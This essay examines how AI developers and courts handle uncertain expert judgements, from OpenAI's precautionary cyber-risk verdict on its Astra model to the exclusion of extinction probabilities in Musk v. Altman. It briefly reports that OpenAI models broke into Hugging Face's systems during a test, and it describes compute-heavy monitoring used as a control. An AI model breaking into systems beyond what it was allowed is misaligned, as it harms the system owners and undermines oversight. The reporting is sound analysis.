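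OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before from its own tests and expert assessments, but it gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring Astra wherever it could act through software tools, and said it would arrange for government agencies and outside organisations to test the model.

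OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives some idea of the delays and extra computing that precautions can involve. A significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

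OpenAI attributes these delays both to the doubt about Astra and to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI began tightening its controls immediately after that incident, so it is unclear how much the phrase "cannot rule out" would have slowed the company down on its own.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

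This time OpenAI described its evidence. Astra scored perfectly on a public benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the tested flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

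The September announcement doesn't say which of these results came after 7 August. Readers can therefore see why OpenAI was convinced by September, but not what changed its mind or how close it had been to that view in August.

The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI describes covered a browser and an operating system. The declaration therefore still required a judgement that success against these two, together with the benchmark results, was enough to infer success against many. That seems reasonable, because both are hard targets and testing more systems first would have delayed the verdict on a model that could already do a great deal of damage. But a company reluctant to declare a crossing could have used the word "many" to justify a delay.

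By September, the company was already doing most of what a Critical verdict would have required during development. This is the strongest practical argument for acting on "cannot rule out". If the rule had required proof, the company might have spent those 25 days developing a Critical model with weaker controls.

It is less clear whether the precautionary finding triggered the whole duty. The framework calls for a halt to development, but OpenAI halted only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. One could argue that OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by setting those requirements, so compliant work could continue. One could also argue that the duty to halt didn't apply until 1 September, because the model was only possibly Critical before then. The framework doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't list "possibly Critical" as a finding.

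Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access. It has also introduced safety cases. Like Anthropic's new policy, this approach gives more weight to an overall argument about risk than to a single threshold.

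### What outside rules ask for

Companies wrote these policies for themselves, whereas the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers who sign it should comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate", so a developer can follow the Code without producing a number.

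The Code is more demanding about uncertainty. Developers must define levels of risk in advance and include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible errors in the assessment. For example, testers may have failed to bring out everything the model could do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. Developers must explain the margin in their report to regulators and state the conditions under which the case for going ahead would no longer hold.

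Suppose a developer thinks that real danger begins at a score of 80 on some test, and that better tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points after release. If it allowed a margin of 15 points for such gains, it would act at a score of 65. The margin addresses the same doubt as "cannot rule out", but the developer has to set it before seeing the score. If it decided afterwards, it could adjust its level of caution to get the outcome it preferred.

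STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers the evidence behind a verdict on a model's chemical and biological abilities. Developers should report what each test measures and why it matters for a real threat, how they scored it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well human experts did, and how the results led to the conclusion. Such details let a reader of the Astra system card notice that one result changes depending on how refusals are treated, or that 12 people determined a threshold. But STREAM is mainly about tests, so a developer could follow it closely and still give its final verdict as a bare yes or no.

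### A verdict with a probability beside it

A verdict has a great advantage over a probability because people can attach duties to it. Once OpenAI calls a model High, the framework requires certain safeguards, and anyone with access can check whether they exist. Employees can report suspected breaches, and it is much easier to report that a High model lacks a required safeguard than that managers are treating a 12% risk as if it were 8%. A verdict also ends a discussion that could otherwise continue until after the release.

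The same framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Outsiders can still use a public verdict to hold the company to account.

Publishing a probability next to the verdict would keep this advantage. A developer could announce: "We are treating this model as having crossed the threshold. Our assessors put the probability that it has at 30%, with individual answers from 10% to 60%. Our policy is to act above 5%." The same duties would apply, but readers could also see how doubtful the case was, how much the assessors disagreed and how cautious the policy is. If the developer later declined to act on another model with a probability of 20%, readers would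 know it had changed its standard.

Using more levels would help a little. OpenAI's original framework had four, and the 2025 version dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in the company's decisions, but they had given readers a rough idea of how a model compared with its predecessors. A probability makes this comparison more precise. It can also express doubt within a level, which is where the doubt about biology has been since July 2025.

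These probabilities would be easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe. Better tests can sometimes show whether a model has a certain ability, and for Astra's cyber abilities the answer came in less than a month. If a developer gave each of ten models a 30% probability of having crossed the threshold, and later tests showed that nine had, it would learn that its estimates were far too low. The check is imperfect because the developer usually runs the later tests and decides what counts as crossing the threshold, and because some cases, such as whether a model can help novices in biology, may stay unresolved for years.

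The most serious objection is that a published number could distort the judgement behind it. An assessor who knows that 5% triggers months of delay may write 4%. The same pressure already acts on someone choosing between "ruled out" and "cannot rule out", but readers cannot detect it from the wording. A company could reduce this pressure by collecting each assessor's estimate privately before any discussion of the release date, and by publishing every estimate instead of one agreed figure.

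## How courts treat expert opinion that falls short of certainty

A judge or jury at the end of a trial has to decide for one side, however doubtful the evidence, whereas a company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can say so, add safeguards and keep testing. One side, usually the one that brought the case, has the burden of proof, which means it loses if it doesn't persuade the court. The standard of proof is how strongly it must persuade. In most civil cases the claim must be more likely true than not, which lawyers often describe as a probability above 50%. In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and courts have mostly refused to express that standard as a number.

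These standards apply to the court's conclusion from all the evidence. An expert supplies only part of that evidence, so she need not be 51% sure that a claim is true. Several witnesses who each give a modest reason to believe a claim can together make it very probable.

The outcome also depends on what the law requires someone to prove. Suppose an engineer testifies that a dam has a 5% chance of bursting within ten years. The people living below it will lose if they have to prove that it will burst, but they may win easily if they only have to prove that it is dangerous, because the engineer can be almost certain that the risk is about 5%.

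### What American judges let experts say

Rule 702 is the main rule on experts in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts and resemble the rules in many states. The side calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, her knowledge will help the court, she has enough facts or data, her methods are reliable, and her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, marks up the amendment that produced this wording. The last requirement was previously that the expert "has reliably applied" her methods.

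*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the committee's reporter, says the amendment took six years of committee work. JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court's "Gatekeeping" Responsibility* explains that the judge should now decide whether an expert's conclusions go beyond what her method can support. For example, an expert whose method supports a probability "between 10% and 40%" should not be allowed to tell a jury that something is "almost certainly" true.

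The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 applies to the expert's method, not to the conclusion. An expert may testify that the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if she probably reached that figure by a reliable method. That test is still hard for forecasts about AI to meet. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it gives wrong answers. SaferAI's panels follow a published procedure, but nobody knows how often their estimates of annual damage are wrong.

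Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on inadmissible material if other experts in her field would reasonably rely on it. A researcher could therefore base an opinion partly on a survey whose respondents never testify. But her side may show the jury such material only if its value in helping jurors assess her opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice, so they may hear her conclusion but less about the basis for it.

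Rule 704 allows experts to give an opinion on the ultimate question, which older law often forbade. The main exception is that experts in a criminal trial can't say whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Rule 403 matters for witnesses on AI risk, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*, because talk of human extinction could sway a jury regardless of the probability the witness gives.

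### A psychiatrist who was "one hundred percent" sure

In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jurors had to find beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" that he would commit violent acts and be a continuing threat to society. The statute set no minimum for that probability, so even a juror who was certain that the risk was 20% couldn't have known from the statute whether that was enough.

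The prosecution called two psychiatrists, neither of whom had examined Barefoot or asked to. Both answered a long hypothetical question about a man like him. The first, John Holbrook, testified "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" that there was a probability of further violence. The second, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". When Barefoot's lawyer raised studies showing that such predictions are unreliable, Grigson replied that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted those studies, and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The jury took an hour to find that further violence was probable. The association later told the Supreme Court that about two in three predictions of long-term violence were wrong.

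In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not forbid psychiatrists from testifying about a defendant's future dangerousness. The majority reasoned that judges and parole boards predict dangerousness all the time, and that it would be odd to let jurors do so while barring psychiatrists. Opposing lawyers could expose bad predictions through cross-examination and by calling their own experts. The majority also remarked that the American Psychiatric Association had not claimed that psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time".

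The Supreme Court majority in Barefoot v. Estelle suggested that a very certain expert is easier for the other side to discredit. At a hearing after the trial, another psychiatrist had said that a doctor who claimed to be 100% sure without examining the patient would be thrown off the hospital's staff for arrogance. The jury heard no such testimony, because Barefoot's lawyer called no expert. Texas law gave poor defendants $500 for investigation and expert evidence.

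A prediction that is wrong two times in three can still be useful. If 10% of convicted murderers would be violent again, a group in which 33% would be is more than three times as dangerous as average. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, answered that anyone with the relevant statistics could predict at least as well as a psychiatrist. Either way, the calibrated statement was "about one in three". Jurors who heard it would have had to decide whether that was enough to execute a man, a decision they didn't face when Grigson put the chance at 100%.

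Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history". *Barefoot* decided a constitutional question a decade before *Daubert*, so it doesn't govern how federal judges apply Rule 702. Its argument that cross-examination is an adequate safeguard is still the usual one for letting juries hear doubtful expert testimony.

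### A neurosurgeon who said "could have been"

Ernest Lewis, a physical education teacher in Pittsburgh, felt a sharp pain in his neck while moving gym equipment in August 1979 and had surgery the next month. To get compensation, he had to prove that the work had caused the injury. The cause wasn't obvious, because he had hurt his neck playing football at university and now coached football at another school. His surgeon testified that the incident "could have been" the cause, directly or indirectly, and agreed that coaching could also have aggravated the problem.

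The official who first decided the claim awarded compensation, but the appeal board reversed the award. Writing for the state court in *Lewis v. Workmen's Compensation Appeal Board*, Barry (1984) upheld the reversal because the surgeon's testimony was equivocal and so could not legally support a finding that work had caused the injury. When the case reached Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, McDermott (1985) stated in *Lewis v. Com* that the doctor must testify that in his professional opinion the injury did come from the work, not that it might have. Lawyers in Pennsylvania still cite this rule.

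The rule doesn't require certainty. Doctors may admit to doubt about the details, as long as they say they believe the work caused the injury and don't take it back. The result is a body of law about phrases, some of which the dissenting judge in the lower court collected:

| Enough to support an award | Not enough |
|---|---|
| "I think" or "I believe" | "could have been" |
| "in all likelihood" | "probably was" |
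| "apparently" | "might have been" |
| "would be consistent with an injury" | |

It is hard to see why a court should accept "in all likelihood" but reject "probably was". A doctor who says that work probably caused an injury has stated exactly what the claimant has to prove, which is that work more likely than not caused it.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because almost anything "could have" caused a bad neck, and an employer who had to pay on a mere possibility would pay for nearly everything. But a court could prevent that by asking the doctor how likely the work was to have caused the injury. Under the Pennsylvania cases, the evidence of a doctor who is 55% sure and says "I believe the lifting caused it" is enough, while that of a doctor who is 80% sure and says "it probably did" may not be. A lawyer preparing the second doctor would tell her to drop the word "probably", because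 the claimant could lose the case if she kept it. Brier, by contrast, designed his score so that forecasters would have no reason to make that kind of change.

Lewis's own surgeon had also given stronger answers, and the dissenting judge pointed out that he had spoken of having no doubt that the slipped disc came from that incident. The majority called it a close case but thought the surgeon's evidence as a whole too uncertain. Because they treated the question as one of law, they could set aside testimony that had persuaded the official who weighed the evidence.

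Weber Gallagher's *When is a Medical Opinion Insufficient* describes a 2019 Pennsylvania case in which a doctor, asked whether work had caused a back injury, answered "that was my presumption, yes". The employer challenged the award, arguing that the answer was equivocal.

### Rules that ask for the doubt

Civil courts in England and Wales, by contrast, allow experts to give qualified opinions. Under the Ministry of Justice's Practice Direction 35, experts must say when they can't reach a definite opinion, for example because they have too little information. Where opinions differ, they must summarise the range and give reasons for their own view. If they can't give an opinion without a qualification, they must state the qualification. Lewis's surgeon could properly write "could have been" in such a report. Lewis might still have lost if a judge had found the evidence too weak, but he wouldn't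 have lost merely because of the surgeon's wording.

The procedure resembles some forecasting methods. The court can direct the two sides' experts to meet, usually without lawyers. The experts then sign a statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why, and what could be done to resolve the disagreement. As in the IDEA protocol, they do not have to agree. The judge may also hear them together, asking each for a view on one issue at a time and inviting them to question each other. The judge may then summarise their positions and ask them to confirm or correct the summary.

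None of this requires experts to give a number, and each side normally still chooses its own expert. Two experts can summarise "a range of opinion" without saying whether 5% or 50% of their colleagues hold each view.

American forensic science has also moved away from rewarding certainty. Forensic experts used to testify to "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase with no agreed meaning. (Holbrook used the psychiatric version of it to support a mere probability.) In 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department, recommended dropping the phrase, and the attorney general told the department's lawyers and laboratories to stop using it unless a judge or the law required it. In a note to the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the committee behind the amendment advised forensic experts to avoid the phrase, and claims of 100% certainty, when their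 methods are subjective. The note makes an exception where the law governing a claim requires a particular degree of certainty, as Pennsylvania's does.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Forensic scientists can report a likelihood ratio without giving an opinion on guilt. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one side's account is true than if the other's is. The court multiplies the odds based on everything else in the case by this ratio.

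The best-known English dispute about the method is *R v T* (2010), an appeal against a murder conviction that rested partly on a shoe print. The prosecution's expert had considered how often a random shoe would match the print. He estimated that a fifth of shoes had the same pattern, about a tenth were of a compatible size, and half were compatible in wear. A matching print was therefore more probable if the defendant's shoe had made it than if some other shoe had, by a ratio of

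5 × 10 × 2 = 100

If the rest of the evidence gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the defendant's shoe made the print, the odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by the expert's likelihood ratio of 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. If the rest of the evidence makes it an even chance, the same print raises the probability to 99%. The expert can't tell which applies, because that depends on witnesses and alibis outside his field, so he should report only the ratio. A common mistake is to take a ratio of 100 to mean a 99% chance that the shoe was the defendant's.

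The footwear expert in *R v T* told the jury only that there was "moderate" scientific support for a match and didn't disclose the calculation behind that view. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It objected to the lack of disclosure and to the calculation itself, because nobody had reliable data on how common the shoes were. It held that, without such data, a footwear expert should give an opinion based on experience and not use a formula.

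The court was right about the concealment, but under its remedy an expert who relies on experience still has to guess how common a shoe is, and the guess is harder to challenge. If the pattern were on 2% of shoes instead of 20%, the ratio would be 1,000 instead of 100. An expert who disclosed the calculation and reported a range from 100 to 1,000 would have given the jury both the evidence and its main weakness.

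The same form of report would suit someone who tests AI models. She could say how much more probable a test score is if the model can help novices than if it can't, and leave the overall probability to people who know about the attackers and the safeguards.

### Paying for a lost chance

Courts can sometimes avoid a yes-or-no ruling on causation by redefining the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), doctors in Washington State failed to diagnose a man's lung cancer promptly, and he died. According to the evidence, the delay cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Under the usual rule his family would get nothing, because he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis. The state's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, and several justices reasoned that the injury was the lost chance of survival and that the doctors should pay in proportion to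 it.

Among 100 such patients, prompt diagnosis would have saved 39 and late diagnosis would save 25, so the delay would kill 14. If a death is worth $1 million in damages, that is $14 million of harm. But 75 patients would die in all, and no family could show that theirs was one of the 14, since the chance is only 14/75, or 19%. Under the usual rule, the doctors would therefore pay nothing. If they instead paid each of the 75 families 14% of the full amount, for the 14 percentage points of lost chance, the total would be $10.5 million. Paying each family 19% would bring the total to about $14 million, which matches the harm.

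The usual rule can also make the doctors pay too much. If the delay had cut survival from 80% to 30%, 70 patients would have died, 50 of them because of the delay. Each of the 70 families could show that the delay was probably to blame, and the doctors would pay $70 million for $50 million of harm.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delay had cut a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, and the House of Lords rejected the idea of compensating him for that lost chance by three votes to two. Such compensation also requires figures like cancer survival rates, which come from following thousands of patients, and a defendant who can pay. For the worst AI accidents there may be no such defendant. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. A lawsuit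 discussed below cites the filing. If money can't repair the damage, a court order is useful only if it comes before it.

### The suits to stop particle colliders

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared that it would create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth, and they relied on scientific testimony to support their case. They argued that American law required the US Department of Energy to produce an environmental assessment because it had helped pay for the collider.

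The judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and didn't control the project, so it wasn't a "major federal action" that required an assessment. In 2010, when the collider was already running, an appeals court upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Standing requires a credible threat of injury that the defendant is causing and the court can remedy. The court considered the plaintiffs' fear speculative and noted that an order against an American agency wouldn't stop a European laboratory.

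A plaintiff can have standing even when the probability of harm is small. In 2006 an environmental group challenged a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Its expert estimated that the rule would give each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them could be expected to get cancer, and the court let the case proceed. This reasoning works because the members' risks are largely separate. If half a million people each face a separate 1 in 200,000 risk, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will be hurt. But if the risk is a single catastrophe that would hurt all of them, and it has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening, the chance that anyone will be hurt is still 1 in 200,000. The test therefore favours claims about diffuse harm over claims about disasters that would kill everybody at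 once.

Germany's Constitutional Court also turned down a complaint about the collider in 2010. It held that the complainant had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause the alleged harm, even when that harm was the destruction of the Earth. It seems right to require at least some reason to think the probability isn't practically zero, however high the stakes.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. The judge can't check the physics, and nearly everyone who can is part of the community that wants the experiment. Johnson argues that the judge should assess how likely the safety experts are to be wrong, using factors that a lawyer can investigate. For example, the judge could examine whether the theories behind the safety argument have changed recently, whether the calculations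 could contain mistakes, whether the people responsible looked hard for dangers or accepted reassurance too easily, and whether the assessors depend on the laboratory for their careers. This approach is similar to Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that an argument is flawed.

Many of these questions suit AI well. METR asked similar ones when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and so found the missing survey answer. But a determined lawyer could raise such doubts about almost any safety assessment, and Johnson's questions don't produce a probability at which the judge should act. They are better at showing that an assessment needs an independent check than that a project should stop. A judge could order only the check, since Rule 706 allows federal courts to appoint their own experts.

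### When the law asks only about danger

Regulators can act on evidence too weak to win a claim for damages, if the legislature has given them the power. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, under a law covering fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers of the additives argued that the agency hadn't proved that lead from petrol was harming anyone. The studies were in dispute, and a panel of judges at first agreed with the manufacturers, but in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) the full appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four.

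The majority reasoned that endangering people means threatening them with harm, even if the harm never happens. Danger depends on both the probability of harm and its severity, so either a small risk of great harm or a large risk of small harm can count. This is close to Palmer and Richardson's rule for precautions, without the numbers. The court was deciding only whether the agency had a rational basis for its judgement, not whether lead was in fact dangerous.

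The experts in *Ethyl* could therefore admit their doubts without losing the case. But the decision depended on the wording of a statute that covered fuel additives, and it doesn't give judges a general power to act against dangerous technology on their own.

### Lawsuits over AI risk in 2026

The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that states and private groups have turned to the courts instead. *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026) reported in September that lawyers were doubtful about suing before a disaster happened. A 2025 attempt shows one of the obstacles. A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company demonstrated adequate safety measures. According to his account, Today Headline's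 *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

The states have relied on both alleged past harm and the risk of future harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters and offered guidance on self-harm. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. They want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Past injuries make it easier to get into court, but a teenager's conversations with a chatbot are weak evidence of whether a later model will escape human control.

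The most ambitious case began on 12 November 2026, when four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court under a state law against unfair business practices. They want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any model more capable than each company's best current one. Their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, also argues that the companies are causing a public nuisance, as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports.

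Federal rules on standing don't bind California's courts, but private groups must still show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, so the groups may get a hearing without first proving that a catastrophe is likely. When deciding on a temporary order, California judges weigh the strength of the case against the harm of waiting, and a greater harm can make up for a somewhat weaker case. Federal courts are stricter, since the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible.

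Much of the groups' evidence consists of statements by the companies' own leaders. The complaint describes the odds of disaster as "terrifying and intolerably high", and Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic among five firms sued over AI control claims* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25% in 2025. Courts generally accept a party's own statements as evidence against it, without the tests they apply to experts. The court could therefore admit Amodei's estimate even if nobody could show that he used a reliable method to reach it. An outside expert who gave the same figure would have to defend her method first.

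Even if the judge accepted the 25% estimate, the decision would depend on how much the order would change the risk. The order would bind five American companies and leave developers elsewhere free to continue, much as an order against the Department of Energy would have left CERN free to run its collider. If the risk were 25% without the order and 22% with it, that reduction of 3 percentage points could still be an enormous benefit. If overseas competitors would take the lead with weaker safeguards, the order might achieve nothing or do harm. To help the court, an expert would need to estimate the risk with and without the order, and say how unsure she was of the difference.

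## Extinction probabilities in Musk v. Altman

In March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled on whether jurors in Musk v. Altman could hear estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He left its board in 2018, and the company set up a profit-making arm the following year. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning the charity into a business for their own gain. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he wanted the defendants to pay the non-profit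 up to $150 billion, and wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

Musk's lawyers argued that the founders set up OpenAI to make AI safe, then abandoned that purpose for profit. This argument is more persuasive to jurors who think AI is dangerous. Musk's expert witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* describes his job as giving background and establishing that AI is dangerous enough to worry about.

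### Russell's four opinions

Russell proposed to give the jury four opinions. OpenAI argued that all four were irrelevant, because he had not studied its safety practices, and unfair, because Musk himself ran a profit-making AI company. It had further objections to the last two.

| Opinion | Further objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | None | Admitted |
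| Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society | None | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least equals humans at nearly everything, despite the risks | Based on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
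| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative, and based on other people's probabilities of extinction | Excluded |

In its motion, OpenAI called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their shared support for the statement makes the insult awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't answer the objection about the probabilities, since someone can sign such a statement without having a figure in mind.

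At a hearing on 13 March, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said she would probably let Russell testify. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least exclude testimony about the risk to humanity's existence. He said Russell had put that risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years without any scientific basis, and that jurors might start to fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers gave no figure of their own and said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk exists.

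Over ten years, those yearly rates add up to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%

The higher figure is close to the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025. The lawyer's range may therefore have been the industry leaders' estimates converted into a yearly rate, which would explain why the two sides disagreed about whether Russell had given a number.

### The order of 25 March

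In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted Russell's first three opinions. She held that he could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments even though he had no opinion on its safety practices. She found his long experience in the field and his evidence of massive private investment a sufficient basis for the third opinion.

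She gave two reasons for excluding the fourth. Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, and an expert can't serve as a "conduit" for hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 703 lets experts draw on hearsay in forming an opinion, but according to Musk's side, Russell had formed no opinion about these numbers. OpenAI couldn't cross-examine the people who had produced the numbers, and cross-examining Russell would have achieved little because he didn't know how they had produced them.

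Her second reason was that, under Rule 403, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

Both reasons concern borrowed numbers, not uncertainty. Gonzalez Rogers didn't criticise Russell's own wording, "could become potentially catastrophic", for being equivocal, though it is at least as equivocal as the "could have been" that lost Ernest Lewis his compensation in Pennsylvania. She didn't reject the subject of AI risk either, since she called his opinions on AI's power and potential risks "directly related to Musk's theory of the case".

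But she excluded the whole fourth opinion, including the part that didn't depend on anyone's figures, without explaining why. Russell's summary of that opinion contains no probability. Her reasoning would have supported barring only the figures and letting him say that unaddressed risks might become catastrophic.

At the end of the order, the judge allowed either side to ask her to reconsider a ruling, including this exclusion, if the other side "opens the door" by raising the matter itself. If OpenAI had told jurors that AI could never cause a catastrophe, for example, Musk's lawyers could have asked her to admit the fourth opinion.

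### The damages expert's 50 to 75%

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted a very uncertain number from another of Musk's experts. C. Paul Wazzan, who calculated the damages, estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. He based the range on four things:

- Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
- the stake proposed for him when the founders drew up a possible division of shares in 2017
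- his current stake in xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023
- his contributions other than money

OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked whichever factors suited him. The judge had also been doubtful. At the March hearing she asked what qualified him to value a start-up in this industry, and she seemed satisfied when she heard that he had funded several companies as a venture capitalist. In the order, she wrote that she didn't have to agree with Wazzan, only to decide whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts. She thought a novel method was acceptable in such unusual circumstances, and left the jury to decide whether he had chosen his factors fairly.

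It would be hard to show that Wazzan's range is more accurate than the extinction estimates. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's history without Musk to see how much the company would be worth, and it isn't obvious how his stake in a company launched in 2023 relates to his contribution to one founded in 2015. The range is also wide. If the defendants had gained $100 billion, its ends would be $25 billion apart.

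The two rulings are still consistent, because OpenAI could question Wazzan's reasoning. Its lawyers could ask what his range would be without the xAI stake, and a juror who found that factor silly could adjust the estimate. Jurors had no way to adjust a 25% chance of extinction that somebody else had given for unknown reasons. Since a court can't measure the accuracy of either number, it is sensible to ask whether the witness can explain and defend it.

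This test does favour experts who are willing to give an estimate of their own. If Russell had declared that, in his own judgement after nearly fifty years of studying AI, the risk was 10% to 25%, the hearsay objection would have been much weaker, although the number would have been no better founded.

The rulings on Russell's third and fourth opinions are harder to reconcile. If experience and some supporting evidence qualify him to say that companies have strong incentives to ignore the risks, they should also qualify him to say that the risks could be catastrophic. One difference is that testimony about corporate incentives is unlikely to make jurors fear for their children. That could justify treating the two opinions differently under Rule 403, but the only prejudice Gonzalez Rogers described in the order came from the probabilities.

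### Russell's argument from an acceptable risk

Russell had already discussed the numbers on 2 December 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes part of it. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI, he called this "the right question" but gave no percentage. He said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. His example was a 25% risk that he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which he took to be a best guess based on everything Acemoglu understood about the technology, safety research and the likelihood of regulation. (Since Amodei had given the same figure, Russell or the transcript may have confused the two names, the kind of slip that is easy to make with borrowed numbers.)

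He then gave an argument that doesn't need a precise estimate:

1. People would accept a risk of extinction from AI only if they could be confident that it was comparable to the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, or lower. He put the acceptable level at about 1 in 100 million a year.
2. Nothing that the heads of AI companies or other experts say gives any reason to believe that the risk is close to that level.
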